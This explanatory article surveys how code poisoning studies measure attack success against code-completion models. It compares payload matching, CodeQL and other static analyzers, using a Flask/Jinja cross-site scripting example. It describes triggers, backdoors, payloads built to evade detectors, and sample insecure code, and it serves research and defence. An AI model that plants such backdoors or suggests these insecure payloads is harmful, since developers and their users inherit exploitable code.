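# How code poisoning studies decide whether a generated completion is vulnerable

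## What has to be decided when a code poisoning attack is scored?

A code poisoning attack corrupts the training data of a code-writing language model so that the model later suggests insecure code in situations the attacker chose. To study these attacks, researchers poison a training set, train a model on it, have the model complete pieces of code, and report the share of completions that are insecure, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on the method used to label each completion as vulnerable or not, which is usually automatic. Studies use different methods, and these do not all test for the same thing.

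### How poisoned code reaches a model

Tools such as GitHub Copilot use large language models to suggest code while a programmer types. The programmer's code so far is the prompt, and the code that the model adds is the completion. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its makers usually pre-train it on a huge general collection of text and code, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on narrower material, such as Python files from public GitHub repositories.

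Anyone can put files in a public repository. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a poisoning attack on code completion and explained why it is easy to get such files into a training set. People who assemble training sets tend to pick repositories by their GitHub stars. At the time, 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories, and online services sold stars. An attacker who can only plant files is limited to data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it and passing it on to others.

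The share of poisoned files can be small. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. When they doubled the fine-tuning set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, the average success rates of their three attacks fell by at most 6.5 percentage points.

Poisoned files teach the model to connect a trigger with a payload. The payload is the specific insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest, and the trigger is whatever in the prompt is meant to elicit it. Sometimes the trigger is an ordinary programming situation, such as choosing an encryption mode. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses explicit triggers, either an import line or a comment about "calling the secure method". *Poison with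 Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the code, so a developer who runs a particular automatic formatter sets off the attack without typing anything unusual. Attacks that add a trigger in either of these ways are usually called backdoors.

### One function, two endings

Most of these studies share an example from web programming. Flask is a Python framework for building websites, and Jinja is the template engine with which Flask fills values into HTML pages. Suppose a site greets visitors by a name that it takes from the web address, and its template file `hello.html` contains the line `<p>Hello {{ name }}</p>`. The developer has written this much:

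```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name")
```

A clean model finishes the function with Flask's own call:

```python
    return render_template("hello.html", name=name)
```

The poisoned model goes to Jinja directly:

```python
    with open("hello.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
```

The two pages are identical for a visitor called Ann, but they differ when the name contains HTML. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, `render_template()` turns on autoescaping for files that end in `.html` and a few similar extensions. Autoescaping replaces special HTML characters, such as `<` and `&`, with harmless codes, so a `<script>` tag in the name appears as plain text. According to Jinja's *API* documentation, autoescaping is off by default for a template object that a program creates directly, so the browser treats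 the tag as a real script. An attacker who gets a victim to follow a link containing a script instead of a name can run code in the victim's browser and, for example, steal login cookies. This flaw is called cross-site scripting and is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of security flaw types.

### The usual experiment

To score an attack, Aghakhani and colleagues set aside 40 files that contain the secure call and were not used in the attack. They cut each file just before that call and gave the model the code above it as a prompt. The model wrote 50 completions per prompt at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), and the researchers reported the temperature at which the attack did best.

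Yan and colleagues made two prompts from each of their 40 files, one with the trigger at the start of the function and one without, and sampled ten completions for each prompt, for a total of 400 with the trigger and 400 without. The prompts without the trigger are a control, since a well-hidden backdoor should have no effect on them. After one pass through the training data, the plainest attack, which puts the payload openly into the training code, produced 154 insecure completions when the prompt included the trigger, a comment, and 3 when it did not. When the trigger was an unrelated import line, the counts were 149 and 78, so much of the insecure code appeared even without the trigger.

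The unpoisoned model is also a control, because models write insecure code even without poisoning. Aghakhani and colleagues found no cross-site scripting in their base model's completions before poisoning. But for 12.5% of the relevant prompts, at least one of ten completions contained path traversal (CWE-22), a flaw that lets users reach files outside the intended folder. On one of Tran and colleagues' test sets, the original model produced the same flaw for 15.7% of the trigger prompts, compared with 87.6% after poisoning.

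There are two common ways to turn such counts into a rate. Write $J(c)=1$ if the judge counts completion $c$ as a success for the attacker and $J(c)=0$ if not, and let $c_{ij}$ be the $j$-th of $k$ completions for the $i$-th of $N$ prompts. Then

$$\text{rate per completion} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(c_{ij}), \qquad \text{attack@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} J(c_{ij}).$$

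Attack@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ completions counts as a success. It is never lower than the rate per completion, and taking more samples can raise it but never lower it. The 154 insecure completions out of 400 give a rate of 38.5% per completion, while the same attack produced at least one insecure completion for 22 of the 40 prompts, or 55%. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, the plain attack averaged 41.88% at $k=10$ and 56.88% at $k=50$. Tran and colleagues generated one completion per prompt, so the two measures are equal in their study.

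A reader can correct for the choice of formula if the study gives the counts. Correcting for $J$ is much harder.

### Payload, weakness, exploitability

Studies define $J(c)=1$ differently. Aghakhani and colleagues counted a completion only if it contained the specific version of the flaw that the attack targeted. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) reused the Flask example in *Beware What You Autocomplete* to trace bad completions back to poisoned files. They likewise defined success as the share of prompts for which the model generates the code the attacker wanted. Tran and colleagues instead joined each completion to its prompt and checked the result with CodeQL, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. They counted any code in which CodeQL found the target type of weakness, whether or not it resembled the training examples. None of these definitions requires that the finished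 program be exploitable.

So one number may stand for any of three facts. The attacker's payload may be present. The weakness may be present in some form, the attacker's or another. Or the program may be exploitable, meaning that an outsider can use the flaw in the place and with the settings in which the program will run. In the greeting function the answers come apart easily:

| How the function ends | Payload present? | Weakness present? | Exploitable? |
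|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Jinja call; template prints the name as it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct Jinja call; template escapes the name by hand | Yes | Depends on whether the template counts | Not through the name |
| Direct Jinja call with `autoescape=True` | Only for a loose text pattern | No | No |
| Returns `f"<p>Hello {name}</p>"` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `render_template()`; template marks the name as safe | No | In the template, not in the completion | Yes |

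Adding the argument `autoescape=True` to Jinja's `Template()` turns on escaping. In *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly*, Willison (2020) rendered a template this way with the name "Simon & Cleo", and the ampersand came out escaped. A text search for `Template(` followed by `.render(` would still match this harmless line.

Escaping by hand is less visible. A template author can write `{{ name|e }}`, as the *HTML Escaping* chapter of Jinja's documentation explains, and that variable is then safe whatever the Python code does. But this line is in an HTML file outside both the prompt and the completion, so a judge that reads only the Python code cannot see it. The toolmakers word their warnings accordingly. The message for Semgrep's *direct-use-of-jinja2* rule, a search pattern for this call, is that direct use "may bypass HTML escaping", and CodeQL's help text for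 its own check also uses "may".

The reverse error is to look only for the payload and miss other flaws. Semgrep's *Prevent XSS for Flask* guide lists other routes to cross-site scripting, including returning a formatted string directly from the function and marking a variable as safe inside the template. If the poisoned model returns a formatted string, the developer ends up with a vulnerable page, but a payload count records a failed attack. A weakness count records a success, even though the poisoning may not have caused the flaw. The right count depends on the purpose of the study. Payload counts measure whether the model learned what the attacker tried to teach it, while weakness counts can help answer that only when compared with results from the unpoisoned model. The danger to users is better measured by counting weaknesses, or by testing exploits if that is possible.

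Exploitability can change while the code stays the same. Jinja's developers write in the API documentation that autoescaping will most likely become the default in a future version. The same payload would then produce an escaped page. A completion can also contain both safe and unsafe calls, a case Gao and colleagues tested separately. A Python function stops at the first `return` it reaches, so an unsafe call after a safe `return` never runs, but a judge that only searches the text will still count it.

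### Why image backdoors are easier to score

Much of the earlier research on backdoors concerned classifiers, especially image classifiers. A backdoored classifier might read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The classifier has a fixed list of labels, and the attacker picks one in advance. The attack succeeds if the output equals that label, so scoring it requires no interpretation. The wrong label is also the harm itself, so it corresponds to both the payload and the weakness in a code poisoning attack.

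The first attacks on code completion still had a more or less fixed list of possible answers. Schuster and colleagues had the model suggest a single attribute, for example ECB, an old encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts equal blocks of text to equal blocks of ciphertext. They could check directly whether ECB was the model's top suggestion. In one attack on a completer based on the language model GPT-2, the share of cases where it was rose from 0% to 100%. Because programmers now let models write whole function bodies, Aghakhani and colleagues moved to payloads of many tokens, which have no fixed list of possible answers.

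Vulnerable completions are hard to separate cleanly from safe ones. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) show that poisoned models produce the same flaw under different variable names and file names, so comparing completions token by token fails. Similar code can also differ in whether it is vulnerable. In their example of disabled certificate checks, where a program stops verifying the identity of the server it talks to, the insecure request and a harmless one may differ by a single argument.

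### The judge as a measuring instrument

A vulnerability oracle is the procedure that a study uses to label a completion vulnerable or not. Tran and colleagues write it as a function $d(v,c)$ that equals 1 if the code $c$ has the weakness $v$ and 0 otherwise. On paper this function is right by definition. In the experiment CodeQL stands in for it, and CodeQL, like any oracle in practice, can be wrong in two directions. With invented numbers for 100 completions:

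| | Oracle's label: vulnerable | Oracle's label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable (40) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Truly safe (60) | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable completions that the oracle labels vulnerable, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of safe completions that it labels safe, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The study would report 36 vulnerable completions when there are actually 40, and the gap can be much wider with other numbers.

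The poisoning literature also uses "true positive" and "false positive" in another sense. In their 2024 experiment, Yan and colleagues use "true positive rate" for the share of completions that contain the payload when the trigger is present, and "false positive rate" for the same share when the trigger is absent. A false positive in this sense is a completion that really is insecure but was generated without the trigger, so the rate does not measure the oracle's mistakes.

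An oracle's sensitivity depends on what "truly vulnerable" means. If it means that the payload is present, a plain text search for `jinja2.Template(` may have a sensitivity close to 100% in the greeting example. If it means cross-site scripting in any form, the same search misses every formatted string, so its sensitivity depends on how often the model writes one.

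## How does matching the attacker's payload work as a judge?

The most direct way to score an attack is to search each completion for the code that the attacker planted. This requires no security analysis during scoring, because the researcher has already determined that the payload is insecure. The researcher must still decide how much of the payload a completion has to contain, and in what form. This was easy when payloads were a single word.

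### One-word payloads

Schuster and colleagues planted three insecure options: ECB mode, SSLv3 (an outdated protocol for secure connections), and a low number of iterations for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. For the first two, they used static analysis to list the attributes that could come next, then rescaled the model's probabilities to sum to 1 over that list. For the third, the list was every number in the model's vocabulary. They then recorded how often the insecure option came first, how often it was in the top five, and its probability.

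Comparing whole names in this way avoids a false match in Python's `ssl` module. A text search for `PROTOCOL_SSLv2` would also match `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which is a sound choice because, despite its name, it excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3.

The three measures can give different results. Before any attack, the completer based on GPT-2 never ranked ECB first but always had it in the top five, so the top-five measure could not rise after an attack. With Pythia, an older neural completer, model poisoning raised the share of files with ECB in the top five from 72.8% to 100%, but the share with ECB in first place rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Both measures are valid. Code editors usually show about five suggestions, so the top-five share reflects whether the programmer sees ECB, while the first-place share reflects more closely whether they are likely to pick it.

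A score based on one word also ignores the rest of the program. Two of the real programs in the case studies used CBC, the mode that counted as the secure alternative to ECB, but an anonymous reviewer noticed that both already misused encryption. One did not validate messages before decrypting them, which might let an attacker recover some of the text, and the other hard-coded a fixed starting value. A model that suggests CBC in either program avoids the payload, but the program is still insecure.

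### Longer payloads

Aghakhani and colleagues planted whole calls, which a model can get partly right or replace with something equally bad. Their SQL trial shows how narrowly they drew the line. SQL injection (CWE-89) is a flaw that lets a user's input become part of a database command. Both of these lines have it:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '%s'", (email,))
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'")
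```

In a safe query, the programmer writes `%s` without quotes and passes the value separately, and the database driver adds the quotes. In the first line, the programmer also puts quotes around `%s`. These pair up with the driver's quotes and leave the value outside both pairs, so the database reads it as part of the command. The study counted this line as vulnerable because it matched the attacker's payload, but did not count the second line, which makes the more familiar mistake of pasting the value straight into the command.

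Counting only completions that match the payload makes it harder to compare a poisoned model with the unpoisoned one. Aghakhani and colleagues say they checked the unpoisoned model for completions with the corresponding CWE. In the SQL trial, they found one for 10% of prompts, with 50 completions per prompt. If this check was broader than the rule for the attacks, subtracting its result from an attack's success rate would understate the effect of the poisoning.

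A strict rule is the right one, though, for the attack that gave *TROJANPUZZLE* its name. The poisoned files never contain the complete payload. In the Flask example, each file has a random word where `render` should be, and the same random word in an import line further up. The model is supposed to learn to copy the word from the import line, which in a real Flask program contains `render`. A completion with the wrong word shows that the model learned the shape of the payload but failed to make the substitution. Only a check for the complete call distinguishes this failure from a successful attack. By that check, the attack succeeded on 20.42% of prompts at ten completions each, about half the rate of the plain attack. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the gap to the substitution being harder to learn.

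### A pattern for the Flask example

Researchers can automate such a check with a regular expression, a formula that describes a text pattern. A simple one for the payload in the greeting function is:

```
jinja2\.Template\(.*\)\.render\(
```

It matches `jinja2.Template(`, followed by anything on the same line, followed by `).render(`. Here are four ways in which a model might finish the function:

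```python
# A
    with open("hello.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)

# B
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)

# C
    with open("hello.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name="guest")

# D
    return "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"
```

| Ending | Pattern matches? | Cross-site scripting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The visitor's input reaches the page unescaped |
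| B | Yes | No | Nothing defines `f`, so the function stops with an error |
| C | Yes | No | The name is a constant that no visitor can change |
| D | No | Yes | The visitor's input reaches the page by another route |

The pattern matches three endings, only one of which is vulnerable, and misses the other vulnerable ending. A stricter pattern can remove the false matches, but it can also miss more vulnerable completions. Requiring `name=name` inside the last brackets excludes C but fails on every test file where the variable has a different name. Requiring `open(` on the line before excludes B, along with any working version that reads the template file differently. Even the loose pattern misses completions that have the same flaw but store the template in a variable on one line and render it on the next.

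A text pattern also matches the payload when it appears in a comment instead of live code. One of the attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues hides the poison in docstrings, blocks of documentation that Python does not run as code. They point out that planting only the payload there would lead the model to write it in docstrings too, so they put whole files inside the docstrings. If some completions still had the payload in a docstring, a plain text search would count them as successes even though the call never runs.

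Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) still used regular expressions in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, where they hid backdoors in the instructions of customized chatbots without changing any training data. In two of their tasks, an exact match is enough, because the attack succeeds if the model labels vulnerable code "safe" or if a comment it writes contains the attacker's web address. For code generation, they targeted the Jinja call and the quoted SQL placeholder, as Aghakhani and colleagues had, and printed the two patterns they used to count successes.

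Readers can see problems in both patterns only because the paper prints them. The Jinja pattern allows no closing bracket inside the brackets of `Template()`, so it matches `Template(page).render(` but not `Template(f.read()).render(`, the form in the original attack, because `read()` contains a closing bracket. The SQL pattern requires a plus sign somewhere after the word `SELECT`. Python joins text with plus signs, so the pattern matches queries built by joining text, but the quoted placeholder that Chen and colleagues set out to plant needs no plus sign. If they ran the patterns as printed, the first could undercount the attack, and their 57.5% success rate for SQL injection measures a different flaw from the one they intended.

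### Working payloads and leftovers

In their 2024 work on the CodeBreaker attack, Yan and colleagues rewrote the payloads so that detectors would miss them. They count a completion as vulnerable only if it contains the "functional malicious payload", whether or not the trigger is present.

The researchers checked 10,800 completions by hand to see how often the model produced a payload that did not work. The completions came from the Flask example with a comment as the trigger, with 400 for each combination of three payload versions, three rounds of training and three temperatures. Each payload version is meant to evade a different detector. The table gives the number of faulty completions of each kind, out of all completions related to the payload.

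| Fault | Version against static analyzers (1,291) | Version against the GPT-4 API (1,368) | Version against ChatGPT (1,007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece before the end is missing, such as the line that opens the file | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The end is missing, such as the rendering call | 3 | 2 | 44 |
| The structure is right but some names are wrong | 24 | 17 | 34 |
| Words from the payload turn up in unrelated code | 9 | 2 | 77 |
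| **Functional payloads** | **97.2%** | **98.2%** | **84.6%** |

They repeated the check for disabled certificate checks and found functional shares of 96.1%, 92.9% and 88.6%.

For two of the versions in the Flask example, then, a loose search for traces of the payload would have come close to the careful count. For the ChatGPT version, it would have counted 1,007 completions, 18% more than the 852 that were functional. It would also have understated the gap between the ChatGPT and GPT-4 versions, because the ChatGPT version produced 63% as many functional payloads but 74% as many completions with any trace of one. Part of the difference comes from the limit of 128 tokens per completion. Yan and colleagues explain that the ChatGPT version needs more tokens, so the limit often cut off its end.

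All four faults concern incomplete or garbled payloads. They don't cover a payload that is complete but harmless, like ending C, or one used with a template that has manual escaping. "Functional" in this study is therefore closer to "the payload is complete" than to "an outsider can exploit it".

Payload matching also assumes that there is one payload, or at least a short list. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) gave every poisoned training example its own piece of harmful code, from a collection of more than 14,000. No single pattern could cover these, so they had the language model GPT-3.5 label each response malicious or normal according to written criteria. They had also wrapped each planted piece in a pair of marker tags, which the models usually reproduced. A judge could have searched for these tags, but the researchers used them to find the harmful code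 and turn it into a comment before testing whether the rest of the program worked. This sometimes failed. With one way of hiding the harmful code, a poisoned CodeLlama model solved 32.9% of the programming problems, compared with 41.5% for the clean model. The researchers attribute such drops to responses that did not follow the expected tag structure. A judge that searched for the tags would have missed harmful code in the same responses.

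### Flaws that nobody planted

Ending D raises the question of how much a payload count leaves out. A user study gives some idea, though it covers programs that people finished with a poisoned assistant, not raw completions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 30 professional developers to write three short programs, one to encrypt social security numbers, one to query a database and one to look up internet addresses. Ten developers had a poisoned tool that completed their code as they typed, ten had a poisoned tool that wrote code from an English description, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers reviewed the programs by hand and distinguished flaws caused by accepting the planted suggestion from all other flaws.

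In the database task, eight of the ten developers with the completion tool wrote a program vulnerable to SQL injection. Three of those programs contained the planted query, and the other five had flaws the developers introduced themselves. Matching the payload would have put the share of vulnerable programs at 30% instead of 80%.

Among the developers whose tool wrote code from a description, all nine vulnerable programs contained the planted query. The reviewers checked each developer's work for a fixed encryption key, a weak encryption mode, SQL injection and command injection. Across these four flaws, the planted code accounted for 33 of 34 cases in the description group and 13 of 24 in the completion group. Matching the payload would therefore have detected 97% of the flaws in the description group and 54% in the completion group, although both tools used the same poisoned model.

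Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to how people worked. Developers with the completion tool mostly began by searching the web, then pasted or retyped what they found. As a result, many of the tool's suggestions never appeared or came too late. A model completing a prompt on its own does none of this, so the 54% doesn't estimate how often a poisoned model's output differs from its payload. It does show that the sensitivity of a payload match does not carry over from one experiment to the next.

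### Attribution

The best argument for counting payloads anyway comes from the ten developers who had no AI tool, because nine of them also wrote a program open to SQL injection. Someone who counted only vulnerable programs would find 90% without a tool and 80% with the poisoned completion tool, and might conclude that the attack did nothing or even made the code safer. Counting payloads identifies the three programs in which the planted code ended up in the developer's work.

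Payload matching works best when the payload is rare. In 18,310 public repositories, Aghakhani and colleagues found the direct Jinja call only seven times, so when a poisoned model writes that call, the poisoning is almost certainly the reason. Their path traversal payload, a call to Flask's `send_file`, occurred 504 times in the same repositories, so a match is weak evidence of poisoning until one subtracts the unpoisoned model's rate. In the developer study, one developer without a tool chose ECB mode unprompted, so payload matching would have wrongly attributed that choice to an attack.

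With a distinctive payload or a proper control, the method shows what the model learned, including whether an attack affects only its targets. When Schuster and colleagues used model poisoning to aim the ECB attack at particular repositories, their GPT-2 completer ranked ECB first in 73.6% of the targeted files and 0.3% of the others. The score does not depend on a scanner's rules, so updates to those rules do not change it. The method also works for payloads that are not security flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues mention that a cloud company might poison a model to recommend its own libraries over its rivals'. No vulnerability scanner would flag such a suggestion, but a search for the library's name would find it.

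The score does not measure the overall level of risk in the model's output. In the path traversal trial, the plain attack succeeded on 72.5% of prompts after two rounds of fine-tuning and on 45% after ten. The model had become less likely to write `send_file` in the way the attacker wanted, but it may have gone back to Flask's secure function or opened the file by some other unsafe route. The score would be 45% either way. Distinguishing the two requires a judge that detects path traversal however the model writes it.

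## How do CodeQL and other static analyzers judge completions, and what do they miss?

Detecting path traversal or cross-site scripting, however the model writes it, requires tracing where a program's data comes from and where it goes. Static analyzers try to do this without running the code. GitHub's CodeQL is the usual choice in research on code-writing models. Tran and colleagues used it to score their poisoning attack, and most studies of methods for making models write safer code also use it.

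### How CodeQL traces a visitor's input

CodeQL first converts the program into a relational database, which records the functions, calls, arguments and variables and the links between them. From these records it works out which values can reach which points in the program. A query then searches for a flaw. For injection flaws, a group that includes cross-site scripting, the query needs three definitions:

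- A source is a point where untrusted data enters the program.
- A sink is a point where such data can do harm.
- A sanitizer is an operation that makes the data harmless.

The query reports any path from a source to a sink that has no sanitizer on it. Take the version of the greeting function that joins strings:

```python
    name = request.args.get("name")
    return "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"
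```

CodeQL's description of Flask lists `request.args` as a source. The assignment carries the value into `name`, and the plus signs carry it into the longer string. Flask sends the function's return value to the browser as HTML, so the `return` line is a sink. Nothing on this path escapes the name, so the query reports cross-site scripting and gives the line numbers. If the developer had written `escape(name)`, the path would have ended there.

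The direct Jinja call is harder to trace because the name goes into `render()` and comes out inside a finished page, and Jinja's own code is usually not in the database. CodeQL can follow the name through the call only if someone has written a model of the library, a short description specifying that `render()` copies its arguments into its result. A separate CodeQL query flags Jinja templates created without autoescaping, wherever their data comes from. CodeQL may therefore flag the attacker's payload or miss it, depending on which queries the researchers ran.

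Researchers also have to decide which analyzer reports make a program count as vulnerable. Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, ran CodeQL's default queries and labeled a program vulnerable if any query reported a CWE. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, ran only queries for specific CWE types. In a poisoning study, the broader rule would count flaws unrelated to the attack as successes for the attack.

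### Pattern rules

A basic rule in Semgrep looks like the code it is supposed to find. A rule for the Jinja payload could be as short as this:

```
jinja2.Template(...).render(...)
```

The three dots stand for any arguments. Semgrep parses the code before matching, so it avoids several problems of regular expressions. It handles the brackets in `f.read()`, ignores comments, and recognizes the call even if the program imports `Template` directly. But this rule does not check where `name` comes from. Semgrep also has a mode that traces data from sources to sinks, so a study that names only the tool leaves unclear which kind of rule it used. Bandit, which analyzes only Python, also parses the program and then runs a list of checks on it.

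The table compares the short rule with a flow query for several endings of the greeting function. It assumes the query includes a model of `render()` and treats `autoescape=True` as a sanitizer.

| How the function ends | Pattern rule | Flow query | Cross-site scripting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Jinja call with the visitor's name | Flags it | Flags it | Yes |
| Direct Jinja call with the constant `"guest"` | Flags it | No report | No |
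| Direct Jinja call with `autoescape=True` | Flags it | No report | No |
| Direct Jinja call; the template escapes the name by hand | Flags it | Flags it | No |
| Direct Jinja call; the line that opens the file is missing | Flags it | Flags it | No, the function stops with an error |
| HTML built by joining strings | No report | Flags it | Yes |

The flow query judges four of the six endings correctly, and the pattern rule judges one correctly. The endings are deliberately awkward, so these counts are weak evidence of general accuracy. Extra rules could fix some of the pattern rule's errors, but improving the flow query's description of Jinja would not fix its two errors. To avoid them, the query would have to read the HTML template and detect that the program cannot run.

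### Why an analyzer misses a flaw

An analyzer can report only what its rules describe. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static analyzers from research papers published up to the end of 2024. Together, they cover 161 of the more than 900 CWE types in the catalogue. Most of the tools concentrate on a few well-known types, such as injection flaws and memory errors. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) points out that CodeQL's rules can be incomplete even for a type they cover.

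Uneven coverage makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Cicalese and colleagues had three models write programs in Python, Java and C from the same prompts, drawn from a list of the most dangerous weaknesses. CodeQL labeled about 41% of the Python programs vulnerable, 8.8% of the Java programs and 0.8% of the C programs. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the languages, the complexity of the programs and the rules for building them. But the same gap would appear if the default C queries caught fewer of the flaws, and CodeQL's labels alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

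Missing or wrong library models cause errors even where a rule exists, as with `render()`. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites FlowDroid, an analyzer for Android apps that uses the same fixed lists of sources and sinks whatever an app is for. As a result, it misses flaws and raises false alarms.

Completions are also short, so they may not show where data comes from. The line `return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)` contains no source for `name`, for example. Joining each completion to its prompt, as Tran and colleagues did, solves this unless the untrusted data comes from another file. Dai and colleagues describe a function that a model wrote to run a backup script, which passes the script's name to the command line with `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`. They count this as command injection (CWE-78), but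 CodeQL reported nothing with either its default or its extended rules for that type. This is probably because `script_name` is a parameter of the function, and no code in the snippet shows an outsider setting it. CodeQL was also arguably right, since the task was to run whatever script the caller provides.

Some flaws are omissions. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes code to store passwords with `sha256(pw)`. The code works, but it leaves out the salt, a random value that programs mix into each password so that attackers cannot look up the hashes in a precomputed table. No part of the line is dangerous in itself, so a pattern rule has little to match. A flow query can detect a missing sanitizer because the source and the sink are both present, but a forgotten permission check often leaves no such pair.

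Rahman and colleagues compared warnings from analyzers, including Semgrep and Bandit, with the results of security tests on generated programs. The analyzers were only slightly more likely to report a flaw of the right CWE type in programs that worked but failed a security test (15%) than in secure programs (12%).

### Semgrep and Bandit against independent tests

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep, with 225 security rules, and Bandit on Python programs that three models had written for three benchmarks. They considered only working programs and counted a program as flagged if either tool reported a problem.

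On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 tasks covering the most dangerous CWE types, between 62.0% and 87.3% of each model's working programs failed at least one security test. The analyzers flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of those insecure programs. BaxBench supplies another 84 tasks, in which models write small web servers that are then attacked with real exploits. RiskyPy has 73 tasks and uses a language model to decide which programs are secure.

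The counts below follow from the percentages that the study reports. They pool three runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B.

| Benchmark and model | Insecure programs flagged (sensitivity) | Safe programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 1 of 13 | 83.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 | 75.0% |
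| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 227 (5.3%) | 3 of 53 | 80.0% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 | 38.6% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 8 of 26 | 68.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 16 of 23 | 60.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 | 47.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 85 of 105 (81.0%) | 54 of 76 | 61.2% |

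The precision on SecEvalPlus is fairly high largely because insecure programs are so common there. For Qwen2.5-72B, 80.0% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 81.1% of all its working programs, so picking programs at random would have been just as precise.

On RiskyPy, the analyzers caught most of the insecure programs because they flagged most programs, safe or not. Among DeepSeek's programs, they flagged 86% of the safe ones. This is largely because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a fairly strong model's solution. The labels, which came from a language model, are also less certain than test results. On 50 programs, they matched two human experts' labels 74% and 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time.

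BaxBench's task instructions can themselves cause false alarms. They require the server to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it, and one Semgrep rule flags this setting. Among the servers DeepSeek generated, the analyzers flagged a slightly larger share of those that withstood the exploits (36%) than of those that did not (32%).

The sensitivity of the same two tools with the same settings thus ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the benchmark and the model. A figure for Semgrep from another study therefore can't be applied to the completions in a poisoning study. Attackers in poisoning studies usually plant well-known flaws, such as the direct Jinja call, and both Semgrep and CodeQL have rules for that call. Sensitivity may therefore be much higher for an undisguised payload than on SecEvalPlus. The low figures are more relevant to the other flaws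 that a poisoned model writes, and to attacks that disguise the payload.

### CodeQL against other analyzers

Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because their method runs the analyzer after every line of code, and CodeQL is too slow for that. They note that its more precise tracing of data could change the results. Dai and colleagues tested CodeQL alongside two other analyzers, Bandit and Bearer. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, CodeQL found no flaw in 99.0% of GPT-4o's programs, while Bandit found none in 74.8% and Bearer none in 64.0%.

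These figures do not show which tool was right. Bearer might have been raising false alarms, and to some extent it was. Dai and colleagues drew a random sample of 44 programs from another benchmark and checked them by hand. The results they print add up to 42 programs, of which 21 were vulnerable:

| Analyzer | Vulnerable programs found | False alarms on safe programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
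| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |

In this sample, CodeQL's warnings were all correct, but it missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. It flagged nothing in 95% of the programs, although only half were secure. Requiring a clean result from all three analyzers would catch more flaws, but it would also combine their false alarms and still miss any flaw that none of them has a rule for.

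### Broken code and missed flaws

A static analyzer finds no flaws in a program that does nothing. Dai and colleagues asked a model for a function that creates files in a folder, and it wrote a working version with a path traversal flaw. When they applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model toward secure code as it writes, the model produced only the import lines and the function's name, with no body, which an analyzer would label safe.

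*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes it, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to flaws that an analyzer reports. The researchers scored the output with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and unit tests for both functionality and security. The percentages are shares of all the programs they requested, including some that SVEN and SafeCoder never produced.

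| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL reports no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| CodeQL reports a flaw | 13.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Passes the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
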